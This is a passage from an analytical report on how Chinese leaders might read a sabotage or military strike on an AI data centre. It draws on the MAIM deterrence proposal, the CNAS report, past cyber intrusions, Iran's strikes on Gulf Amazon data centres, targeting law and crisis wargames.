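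Crisis instability and misinterpreted warning both have milder, non-nuclear versions that apply better to a data centre outage. Beijing might fear losing control of its conventional forces and use them while it still could. This fear makes sense only if the PLA depends on the data centre, or if leaders think it does. During a crisis over Taiwan, Beijing might also mistake the outage for the start of a war. Leaders could make that mistake even if the PLA ran nothing in the data centre.

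Acton's radars and satellites also differ from a data centre in that everyone knows they have military uses. A planner who wants to slow Chinese AI research by attacking a data centre might therefore fail to consider how the PLA will react, which a planner targeting a Chinese radar would have to do.

### Proposals to stop a rival's AI

Some American strategists have seriously considered attacks on AI projects. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that governments would sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival build a superintelligence, an AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,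 and thought it already described relations between the leading AI powers.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay that discusses the proposal, quotes its reasoning that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would be "a severe national security emergency", so "states will act to disable threatening AI projects". This would keep the peace only if the government whose project is sabotaged accepts the loss and backs down.

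Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), sets out that assumption more openly in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He supposes that the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. He estimates a chance of about 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would attack and delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25% that all three would happen.

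Delaney says the roles could be reversed, but his last figure shouldn't be applied to Beijing. He expects Washington to give way partly because American voters would rather avoid a nuclear war than win the AI race, and Xi doesn't answer to voters. Delaney also thinks Washington would probably escalate if China sabotaged American AI while racing ahead with its own. By the same reasoning, Beijing would probably escalate if Washington crippled a Chinese project while letting OpenAI and Anthropic continue theirs.

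Delaney's assessment of the proposal draws on critics at IAPS, RAND and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr wrote the RAND reply. One objection, which closely resembles the problem of the shared data centre, is that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that an attack "may be seen as more escalatory than intended".

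Another objection is that nobody has agreed when an AI project becomes dangerous enough to attack. AI improves gradually, so no distinct event, like a nuclear strike, marks the threshold. The usual answer is that a government can start with mild sabotage and make its limits clear by doing more if the rival carries on, but this works only if the rival understands why it was attacked. If engineers in northern China found that their machines had stopped, they couldn't tell from the damage whether the attacker wanted China to slow its AI development or stay away from Taiwan, and an attacker that wanted to remain anonymous couldn't explain.

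Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres built in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, to reduce deaths and the risk of escalation. China's western hubs are remote, but they handle work for customers all over the country, so their distance from military bases doesn't prove that the PLA has nothing there.

### The CNAS report and its Chinese readers

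*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI) is imminent or already exists. AGI means AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. The report's author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. In the summary, he recommends that American officials play through a scenario to work out when and how they might prevent China from building AGI. He also wants Washington to set up diplomatic channels with Beijing on AI.

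Press coverage focused on what form the intervention might take. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes Stokes as writing that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com, reports that Stokes called bombing the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

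Beijing would probably react more strongly to bombs than to malicious code, because bombs are more likely to kill people and governments hack each other all the time. But its reaction would also depend on what it thought the attacker had hit. If leaders believed that a data centre processed intelligence for the PLA, they might take a cyberattack on it more seriously than an explosion at a half-built one.

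Chinese leaders might also doubt that anyone would attack a data centre to stop AGI. CNAS finds AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but doesn't guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley. Delaney says influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that language models will lead to superintelligence. Leaders who thought AGI was a distant fantasy would find the real motive hard to believe and might look for a more familiar one, such as preparation for war.

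The report got attention in China. In early September 2026 the nationalist news site Guancha ran a commentary under a headline that called the idea "utterly reckless". The version on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, describes the data centres as civilian infrastructure and says that technological competition is no reason to declare war. It concedes that a think tank's report isn't a decision by the American government but says such talk poisons the atmosphere. The next day Kankan News, a Shanghai outlet, ran a headline in which an AI expert said the Americans were talking this way because they were rattled.

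None of this is official policy. The commentary on 华侨网 doesn't mention the PLA, but that is poor evidence of what Xi would suspect in private, because a writer who wanted to condemn the proposal would have little reason to bring up military customers. The commentary does show that Chinese writers can present an attack on a data centre as a step towards war without claiming that the PLA uses it.

The publicity could make Chinese leaders less likely to misread an attack on an AI data centre as a threat to their command systems. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, argues that leaders may respond with more restraint if they know that an attack on a shared system could have a conventional motive. Similarly, Chinese leaders who have heard of Stokes's report already know of a reason, unrelated to the PLA, why someone might attack an AI data centre. But they would also be quicker to blame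 Washington, perhaps even for an accident.

### Four facilities in the first hours

How much the PLA would lose depends on the facility. The table applies the public evidence to four types of facility, on the assumption that the PLA mostly runs AI models on its own machines but rents some computing.

| Facility | What the PLA would probably lose | How soon it would matter | What leaders could know in the first hours |
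|---|---|---|---|
| A company's training cluster | The next version of a model | Months | Training has stopped, and the PLA's own copies still work |
| A commercial cloud region | Any service that a unit rents there | Minutes, if the unit has no backup | Which services are down, but perhaps not every military user |
| A state hub | Rented services, and possibly communications that share its cables or power | Minutes to days | How much computing has gone, but not how much of it was military |
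| A supercomputing centre with defence users | Weapons simulations, and data without a backup | Weeks to months | Defence organisations are among its customers |

The Modern War Institute at West Point says companies can use more than 100,000 chips to train a model, about fifty times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. If an attack on a training cluster destroyed a two-month run and every saved copy of the unfinished model, the company would need another two months on similar machines, plus the time it took to find them. The PLA would then wait longer for its next model. Somebody trying to stop Chinese AGI would also be most likely to target a training cluster, so leaders who knew about that debate would have a good non-military explanation for the attack.

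If the company also ran models for customers in the same building, the attack would have more immediate effects. The training cluster would then resemble a cloud region, a group of nearby data centres that a company runs and rents out to many customers. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force has already agreed to rent AI chips from a commercial provider. If its programs ran in the affected region, supply planning or a hospital system could stop within minutes. An intelligence unit that rented its computing could lose its analysis just as quickly, although nobody has published evidence that any such unit rents computing.

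A cloud failure would also confuse leaders. Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain served customers throughout the Middle East when Iran attacked them in March 2026, according to The Intercept (2026). After a similar attack in China, reports would come in from banks, hospitals and ministries, and perhaps from one PLA office. That military report could easily get more attention in Beijing than all the civilian ones. If the office had rented its machines through a reseller, the cloud company might not know what it used them for.

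An attack on a state hub would look bigger and more political. Qingyang alone could soon have about 9% of China's AI computing capacity. The monitoring platform at Peng Cheng Laboratory covers most of the country's AI computers, so officials could presumably learn within minutes how much capacity had gone offline. The size of the loss would alarm them well before they knew whether any of that capacity mattered to the PLA.

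If the attack damaged a military network that shared the hub's cables or power, leaders could be wrong to think the damage was intentional, because the attacker might not have known that the PLA's cable was there.

The supercomputing centre is the easiest of the four to mistake for a military target. The Tianjin centre has defence agencies among its clients, and researchers from the Zhengzhou centre have published work on military planning. Officials could find such connections in a customer list within an hour. They would also find it less convincing that the attacker wanted to stop China from developing AGI, since the best Chinese models come from commercial laboratories. Yet losing the centre would barely affect the PLA's ability to fight in the week of the attack.

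In all four cases, leaders would probably learn what had stopped working before they learned why. The Information Support Force could check military networks fairly quickly. Investigators might need weeks to tell sabotage from a fault and longer to identify a culprit, and they might never learn what the culprit wanted.

### Seeing too much or too little

Chinese leaders could mistakenly see an attack on the military even if the PLA had lost nothing. A quick check of military networks might prevent this mistake, but it would be less reassuring if leaders expected more attacks.

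Suppose they begin by thinking it equally likely that the attacker was after the PLA or after Chinese AI. They then find that every military network still works. They think an attacker who was after the PLA would have left its networks untouched only one time in ten, and that an attacker who was after AI would have done so nine times in ten. The probability of a military motive should then fall from 50% to 10%:

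(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1

But suppose they suspect that this is the start of a longer campaign, and that the attacker would save the military networks for later. They might then think there is a 70% chance that an attacker targeting the PLA would leave its networks alone at first. The same discovery then lowers the probability only to about 44%. These numbers are invented, but the difference between them is realistic. In an ordinary month, working military networks are good evidence that nobody was targeting the PLA, but they may be very weak evidence in a week when Beijing expects a war over Taiwan.

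Washington could try to reassure Beijing by saying that it hadn't targeted the PLA. CNAS says that after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for AI talks, and American officials could use a channel like this to deliver the message. But they would have to admit to the attack, and a government that was planning to strike the PLA would also deny targeting it.

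Leaders could also make the opposite mistake and judge an attack to be limited because the PLA's own copies of the models were still running. Those copies might have stopped receiving new data, so that analysts kept getting fluent answers based on old information. A contractor might have been doing the PLA's work on rented machines instead. Or the intruders might also be inside military networks but not yet have acted there.

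This mistake would make an immediate war less likely, but it could lead to escalation later. If Beijing did little, the attacker might decide that data centres were safe to hit and attack another one. If the second attack disabled something the PLA needed, Chinese leaders might conclude that both attacks had been part of one military campaign and respond to both.

An attack on most data centres in peacetime would probably have a limited military effect, because the PLA buys so much of its own hardware. The bigger danger is therefore that Beijing overestimates the effect, especially during a crisis. A foreign government could increase that danger if its analysts read the same procurement records, conclude that the PLA runs its own copies of the models, and advise that Beijing will stay calm. They would be assuming that somebody in Beijing checks, gets the right answer, and tells Xi before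 he decides what to do.

### An attack could be grave even if the PLA lost nothing

Many people would object that who uses the data centres matters less than the attack itself. According to the commentary on 华侨网, William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that any strike on Chinese data centres would risk a war between two nuclear-armed countries. His warning applies regardless of who rents the computers. A strike would violate Chinese sovereignty, might kill Chinese workers, and could stop payments and hospital systems across several provinces. Xi would also be under pressure not to look weak.

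The case for MAIM gives Beijing another reason to react strongly. Its supporters think a government would attack a rival's AI because falling too far behind could threaten its own survival. If Chinese leaders agree about the stakes, they will see the destruction of their best AI project as a threat to China's survival, which is worse than losing a PLA translation service. If they don't agree, they may treat the attack more like an assault on any other large industry, which would still be very serious. Anyone who expects Washington to risk a war over AI but Beijing to accept such an attack quietly has to explain why AI would matter less to Beijing.

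The PLA's use of the data centre could affect Beijing's response, even though the objection is right about how serious an attack would be. Leaders who thought the attack was economic could take weeks to investigate, and might respond with sanctions or a cyberattack on an American company. If they thought somebody was trying to cut them off from their own forces, they would have a reason to act within hours, and American military networks would be an obvious target.

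## Past attacks and wargames: how governments have reacted

Nobody is publicly known to have bombed or wrecked an AI data centre in China, so there is no record of how Beijing responds to such an attack. The closest Chinese cases are computer break-ins, some at institutions that work for the military, that Beijing blamed on American hackers. In 2026 Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf and gave a military reason. Wargames can simulate crises that haven't happened, but hardly any of the players have been Chinese.

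### Break-ins that Beijing blamed on Washington

Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an does research on aircraft, spacecraft and underwater vehicles. It is one of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities with close ties to the arms industry. In June 2022 the university said that foreign hackers had attacked it, and the local police opened a case. That September China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center and Qihoo 360, the antivirus company with its own cyber militia unit, blamed the US National Security Agency (NSA). They said the agency had used 41 hacking tools and stolen more than 140 gigabytes of data.

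The foreign ministry condemned the operation, and a senior diplomat protested to the American embassy. If Beijing did anything more, it did so in secret. Beijing complained mostly about stolen research, which makes sense because the target was a university that trains missile designers but doesn't command troops.

The National Time Service Center, also in Xi'an, is a better test. It generates Beijing Time, and its users include phone networks, banks, power companies and the defence sector, according to *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time* (Cui, 2025). Radios, radars and weapons often need very accurate clocks, so the PLA could lose a service it uses if the centre's signals failed.

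In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, accused the NSA of a long campaign against the centre. It said that in March 2022 the NSA began stealing information from employees' phones through a flaw in a foreign brand's messaging service, and that in April 2023 it started using stolen passwords to get into the centre's computers. The ministry also said that between August 2023 and June 2024 the NSA used 42 hacking tools on the centre's internal networks and tried to reach a high-precision ground-based timing system.

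The ministry made this public in a WeChat post (Fortune, 2025), about sixteen months after the last activity it described. By then its officers had collected evidence and helped the centre improve its defences. The post warned that an attack could have cut off communications, disrupted banks, caused power cuts and made space launches fail. Cui's account mentions defence only in the list of sectors that use the centre, and in that account the ministry doesn't accuse the NSA of trying to disable military command.

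That is fairly good evidence that Chinese leaders don't automatically treat a break-in at a shared facility as an attack on the PLA. They had named a culprit, the target had defence users, and they believed the intruders had gone after a system whose failure could cause chaos. PLA textbooks would class this kind of reconnaissance as preparation for an attack. Even so, China's public response was to accuse the culprit and improve some security.

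The attacks on DeepSeek in January 2025 involved AI more directly but had less to do with the military. On 27 January, just after its chatbot became famous, DeepSeek limited new registrations, citing "large-scale malicious attacks". The Chinese security company QiAnXin described floods of traffic meant to overload the service and attempts to guess passwords, many of them from internet addresses in the United States. Chinese state media repeated this. An American address is poor evidence of an American attacker, because attackers routinely use other people's computers. No Chinese ministry appears to have formally accused the US government.

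DeepSeek had no publicly known military role at the time, although a few PLA requests had already named its models. The State Department alleged five months later that the company had helped China's armed forces. The attacks also affected only DeepSeek's own service, so a PLA unit using a downloaded model would have noticed nothing. Beijing had little reason to see the attacks as military, and there is no sign that it did.

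Chinese police have gone beyond publicity at least once. In April 2025, police in Harbin offered rewards for information on three people they called NSA agents. They accused the three of attacking the computer systems of the Asian Winter Games and infrastructure in the surrounding province, including defence research institutes. This legal step was largely symbolic because the three are unlikely ever to travel to Harbin.

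### Why calm about hacking says little about bombs

Nothing broke in Xi'an, and the Ministry of State Security had more than a year to investigate in peacetime. It could also decide whether and when to tell the public. If a data centre in Ningxia burned down, pictures would be on social media within minutes, and Xi might have to say something before anyone knew the cause.

Governments also expect to be spied on. Chinese hackers break into American networks too, so if Beijing answered espionage with force, it would be punishing something it does itself. It does not blow up American buildings, so that reason for restraint would not apply to a physical attack. The attacks on DeepSeek disrupted a service only briefly, and engineers could restore it without replacing thousands of chips.

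The public record could also be misleading. If the Cyberspace Force had retaliated by breaking into an American network, neither government would necessarily have admitted it. Beijing chooses which intrusions to publicise and might well have kept quiet about one that damaged a military system.

The best-known case of physical destruction dates from May 1999, when American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, killing three Chinese journalists. American officials said they had meant to bomb a Yugoslav arms agency but had the wrong address. Chinese officials rejected that explanation, suspended military contacts with the United States, and let furious crowds besiege the American embassy in Beijing, but China did not use force.

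In 1999, Chinese leaders assumed that the Americans had hit China's embassy in Belgrade on purpose, which supports the fear that they would assume the worst about an explosion at a data centre. Their restraint afterwards is only weak evidence that they would show restraint again, because China was far weaker then and losing the embassy did not affect its ability to defend itself.

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centres

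The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The strikes started fires and cut the power, and the firefighting caused further damage. Soon afterwards, a drone strike nearby damaged a third Amazon centre, in Bahrain, as Amazon confirmed in service updates reported in Capacity's *Data centres in the line of fire* (2026).

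People in the UAE lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. Cloud companies normally keep copies of data in several centres so that if one fails another can take over, but Iran had hit two in the UAE on one day, and service there was still disrupted on 11 March. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. It describes the Emirati strikes as very probably deliberate, partly because many of Iran's other strikes in the Gulf were fairly precise.

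On 1 April Bahrain reported a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, and the next day Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed to have targeted an Amazon facility in the country, according to Noon Post. Iran struck Amazon in Bahrain again on 21 July. By August the two sides had attacked at least five data centres in the region, according to *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026). Goldman dates the first attack on the Bahraini site to 30 April, which conflicts with the reports from early April.

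Iran gave a military reason from the start. State television said that the Revolutionary Guard had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work, though Just Security points out that it is hard to see how attacking the centres would reveal what their computers were doing. On 11 March the semi-official Tasnim news agency listed dozens of sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others as "Enemy Technology Infrastructure", according to The Intercept. By July Iran gave a more specific reason, saying it had hit Amazon again because the company provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

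Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but there is no public evidence that any military used the Gulf data centres that Iran struck. American rules require cloud contractors to keep the government's data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorises an exception. If American forces did use the Gulf centres, according to Just Security, they were probably running AI near the fighting to save time rather than storing data.

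Iran apparently considered Amazon's data centres military targets because Amazon served the American military, whatever was running inside them. Andrew Reddie, a professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that data centres "don't carry a sticker" identifying military data and that to Iran an Amazon site might as well have an American flag painted on it.

Chinese leaders could expect Washington to reason the same way about an Alibaba data centre, since the Pentagon has officially called Alibaba a Chinese military company.

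Iran may have had other motives. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran wanted to create hesitation about the UAE's plans to build AI infrastructure. Goldman describes a strategy of answering military power with economic pain, for which an expensive and almost undefendable data centre is an ideal target. All of these motives could be true at once, but analysts were still proposing different ones months later, even though Iran had announced one. An anonymous cyberattack on a Chinese data centre would be harder to interpret.

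### How the Gulf states and Washington responded

The Gulf states don't seem to have treated the strikes as attacks on their military capacity. Bahrain's interior ministry announced the April fire and said civil defence teams had put out a blaze at "a company facility". Amazon told customers to back up their data in other regions. Reports from the UAE were about people who couldn't get into their bank accounts, not failed air defences.

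Both countries had good reasons not to mention any military use of the Amazon sites, even if they knew more than they said. The Gulf states want foreign companies to keep building data centres there, and admitting that American forces used the sites would have supported Iran's excuse for bombing them.

Washington's view is less clear. Goldman says that the United States "responded by attacking one of Iran's" data centres, which suggests retaliation in kind. But Noon Post cites a Bloomberg report that the United States and Israel struck two data centres in Tehran in the early weeks of the war, and that one was linked to the Revolutionary Guard. American planners may have chosen that one because of the link rather than in response to Iran's actions against Amazon.

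The war also makes the reactions a poor guide to what Beijing would do. The governments concerned were already at war, with Iran firing hundreds of drones and missiles at its neighbours, including at American bases, so they didn't have to decide whether an attack on a data centre meant war. Chinese leaders facing a single unexplained attack in peacetime would have to decide that.

### When a data centre becomes a lawful target

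The legal argument over the Amazon strikes could shape how Beijing interprets an American attack. Under the law of armed conflict, a data centre is civilian unless it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security explains that the owner's contract with a military isn't enough, because the building itself must serve the military or be about to. An attacker in doubt should presume the building is civilian.

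According to Just Security, a data centre doesn't count as a military target just because it trained a model that a military later deployed. By this standard, the PLA's use of downloaded DeepSeek models wouldn't make DeepSeek's training cluster a lawful target, but a centre that was running a model for PLA analysts would be one.

When the military uses part of a data centre, lawyers disagree about how an attacker must treat the rest. In the American and Israeli view, the whole building becomes a military target, and an attacker needn't weigh the damage to civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that damage and avoid it where possible, perhaps by using a cyberattack to disable only the military's servers.

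These rules could lead Chinese officials to see an American bombing as aimed at the military, even if its planners didn't intend that. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders should presume that a building is civilian unless their information indicates otherwise. If they bombed a commercial data centre in China, Chinese officials could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon believed the PLA was using it. They might instead conclude that Washington ignores its own manual, which would also worry them.

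### A wargame about hacked nuclear forces

Wargames let researchers give many groups the same crisis and change one detail. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes the largest relevant one, with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of an invented country with nuclear weapons. An equally strong neighbour had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

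The researchers randomly gave teams different information about cyber weapons. Some learned that they could break into the neighbour's nuclear command system and prevent a launch. Some learned that the neighbour could do this to them. Others learned both or neither. The researchers used extreme wording, with a high probability of success, to see what would happen in the worst case.

| What the team was told | Put nuclear forces on alert, milder scenario | Used nuclear weapons, severe scenario |
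|---|---|---|
| It could hack the neighbour, and the neighbour could hack it | 38% | 11% |
| Only it could hack the neighbour | 41% | 21% |
| Only the neighbour could hack it | 28% | 0% |
| Neither could hack the other | 28% | 0% |

Every team that used nuclear weapons had a cyber weapon of its own. The teams that could only be hacked used none. Many of their players said the weakness made them more careful, and some doubted that their nuclear weapons would work. Many strategists had feared instead that a country would fire its nuclear weapons early if it thought it was about to lose control of them. Only about ten teams used nuclear weapons, so the difference between 21% and 11% depends on a few decisions.

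This result is mildly reassuring about how Beijing might react to an attack on a data centre. If people don't rush to use nuclear weapons when they learn that somebody can disable their nuclear command, they probably won't do so over an attack on a cloud region. But the players only heard about a weakness, and nobody attacked them during the game. They never had to work out an attacker's intentions after a system failed, as Chinese leaders would. They also had no live opponent and finished both scenarios in about three hours.

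Some teams chose dangerous ways to protect themselves. One gave lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch nuclear weapons if the neighbour successfully attacked the team's nuclear command system, and planned to tell the neighbour about this. Others wanted to automate retaliation.

Players were much less worried about their own hacking. In the severe scenario, more than 80% of the teams with the cyber weapon used it, and just over 30% of the teams without it included it in their plans anyway. Many thought it a "less escalatory option", partly because the victim might not find out who was responsible. In the milder scenario, 30% of teams launched cyberattacks on civilian targets. So people from much the same background could see hacking a nuclear command system as a low-risk move or as grounds for nuclear retaliation, depending on whether they were the attacker or the target. A government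 planning to sabotage a Chinese data centre could likewise underestimate how seriously Beijing would take the attack.

None of the players came from mainland China. Americans made up 71%, and the other nationalities listed included Taiwan, India and Pakistan. Many players were experienced officials, officers or academics, so the game is useful evidence of how educated people handle such a crisis, but not of how Party leaders would. Groups in the game also restrained their members. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team. That is hard to imagine in Beijing, with only Xi and one general left on the Central Military Commission.

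### Do people mind cyberattacks less?

Schneider and colleagues cite a 2019 survey experiment by Sarah Kreps and Schneider that asked members of the American public about attacks on the United States carried out by different means. Respondents were less willing to support military retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical one, even when they thought the damage was comparable. Schneider has seen something similar in wargames, and says in The Record's *Wargames director Jackie Schneider* that cyberattacks, such as a hack of the power grid, get a completely different response from physical attacks.

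Case studies mostly show the same pattern. Schneider and colleagues summarise a growing body of research that finds little or no evidence that cyber operations make crises more violent. If Chinese leaders react in the same way, malicious code that wrecks a data centre's cooling system would be less likely to start a war than a missile that wrecks the same data centre. The quiet response to the alleged attacks on the Time Service Center is consistent with this.

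But the survey's respondents were American voters, and Xi does not depend on the opinions of American or Chinese voters. The respondents also knew they were reading about a cyberattack and how much damage it had done. Chinese leaders might not know either of these things in the first hours. If they thought the code was the first move in a larger attack, they might take little comfort in knowing that nobody had used explosives yet.

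### Games about AI, and one with Chinese players

American researchers have begun to run games about advanced AI, but these mostly test how Washington would respond. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of exercises at RAND, the American research organisation, on a scenario called "Two Moonshots". In each exercise, someone playing the national security adviser leads the participants through a crisis on the way to artificial general intelligence. The exercises are meant to help the United States prepare. Their results may help American officials predict what their colleagues would recommend, but officials can't use them to predict how Beijing would respond.

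*Red Kraken*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that cyber coercion will accelerate as hackers adopt AI agents, and argues that the only way to stay ahead of it is to model it. It recommends that American officials work with the Department of War to map the commercial software, cloud providers and AI systems that support military mobilisation. If the American government still needs to make such a map, Chinese leaders may not have a complete one for China either.

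Games with real Chinese players are much rarer. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a private crisis simulation in the 2010s that Swaine helped organise and the American military funded. The crisis was a dispute at sea between China and the Philippines. The American team moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to show restraint. This alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now harder to hit and ideally placed to launch attacks.

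This is one episode, and Swaine tells it to support his argument that Washington should do more to reassure Beijing. A carrier is also obviously a weapon, unlike a data centre. Still, the Chinese players judged the move by what the carrier could now do, much as Chinese experts had judged the THAAD missile-defence system. An attacker might choose a remote commercial data centre in Gansu to avoid threatening the PLA, but officers in Beijing could conclude from this choice that the enemy had started with a poorly defended target and was keeping its best weapons for later.
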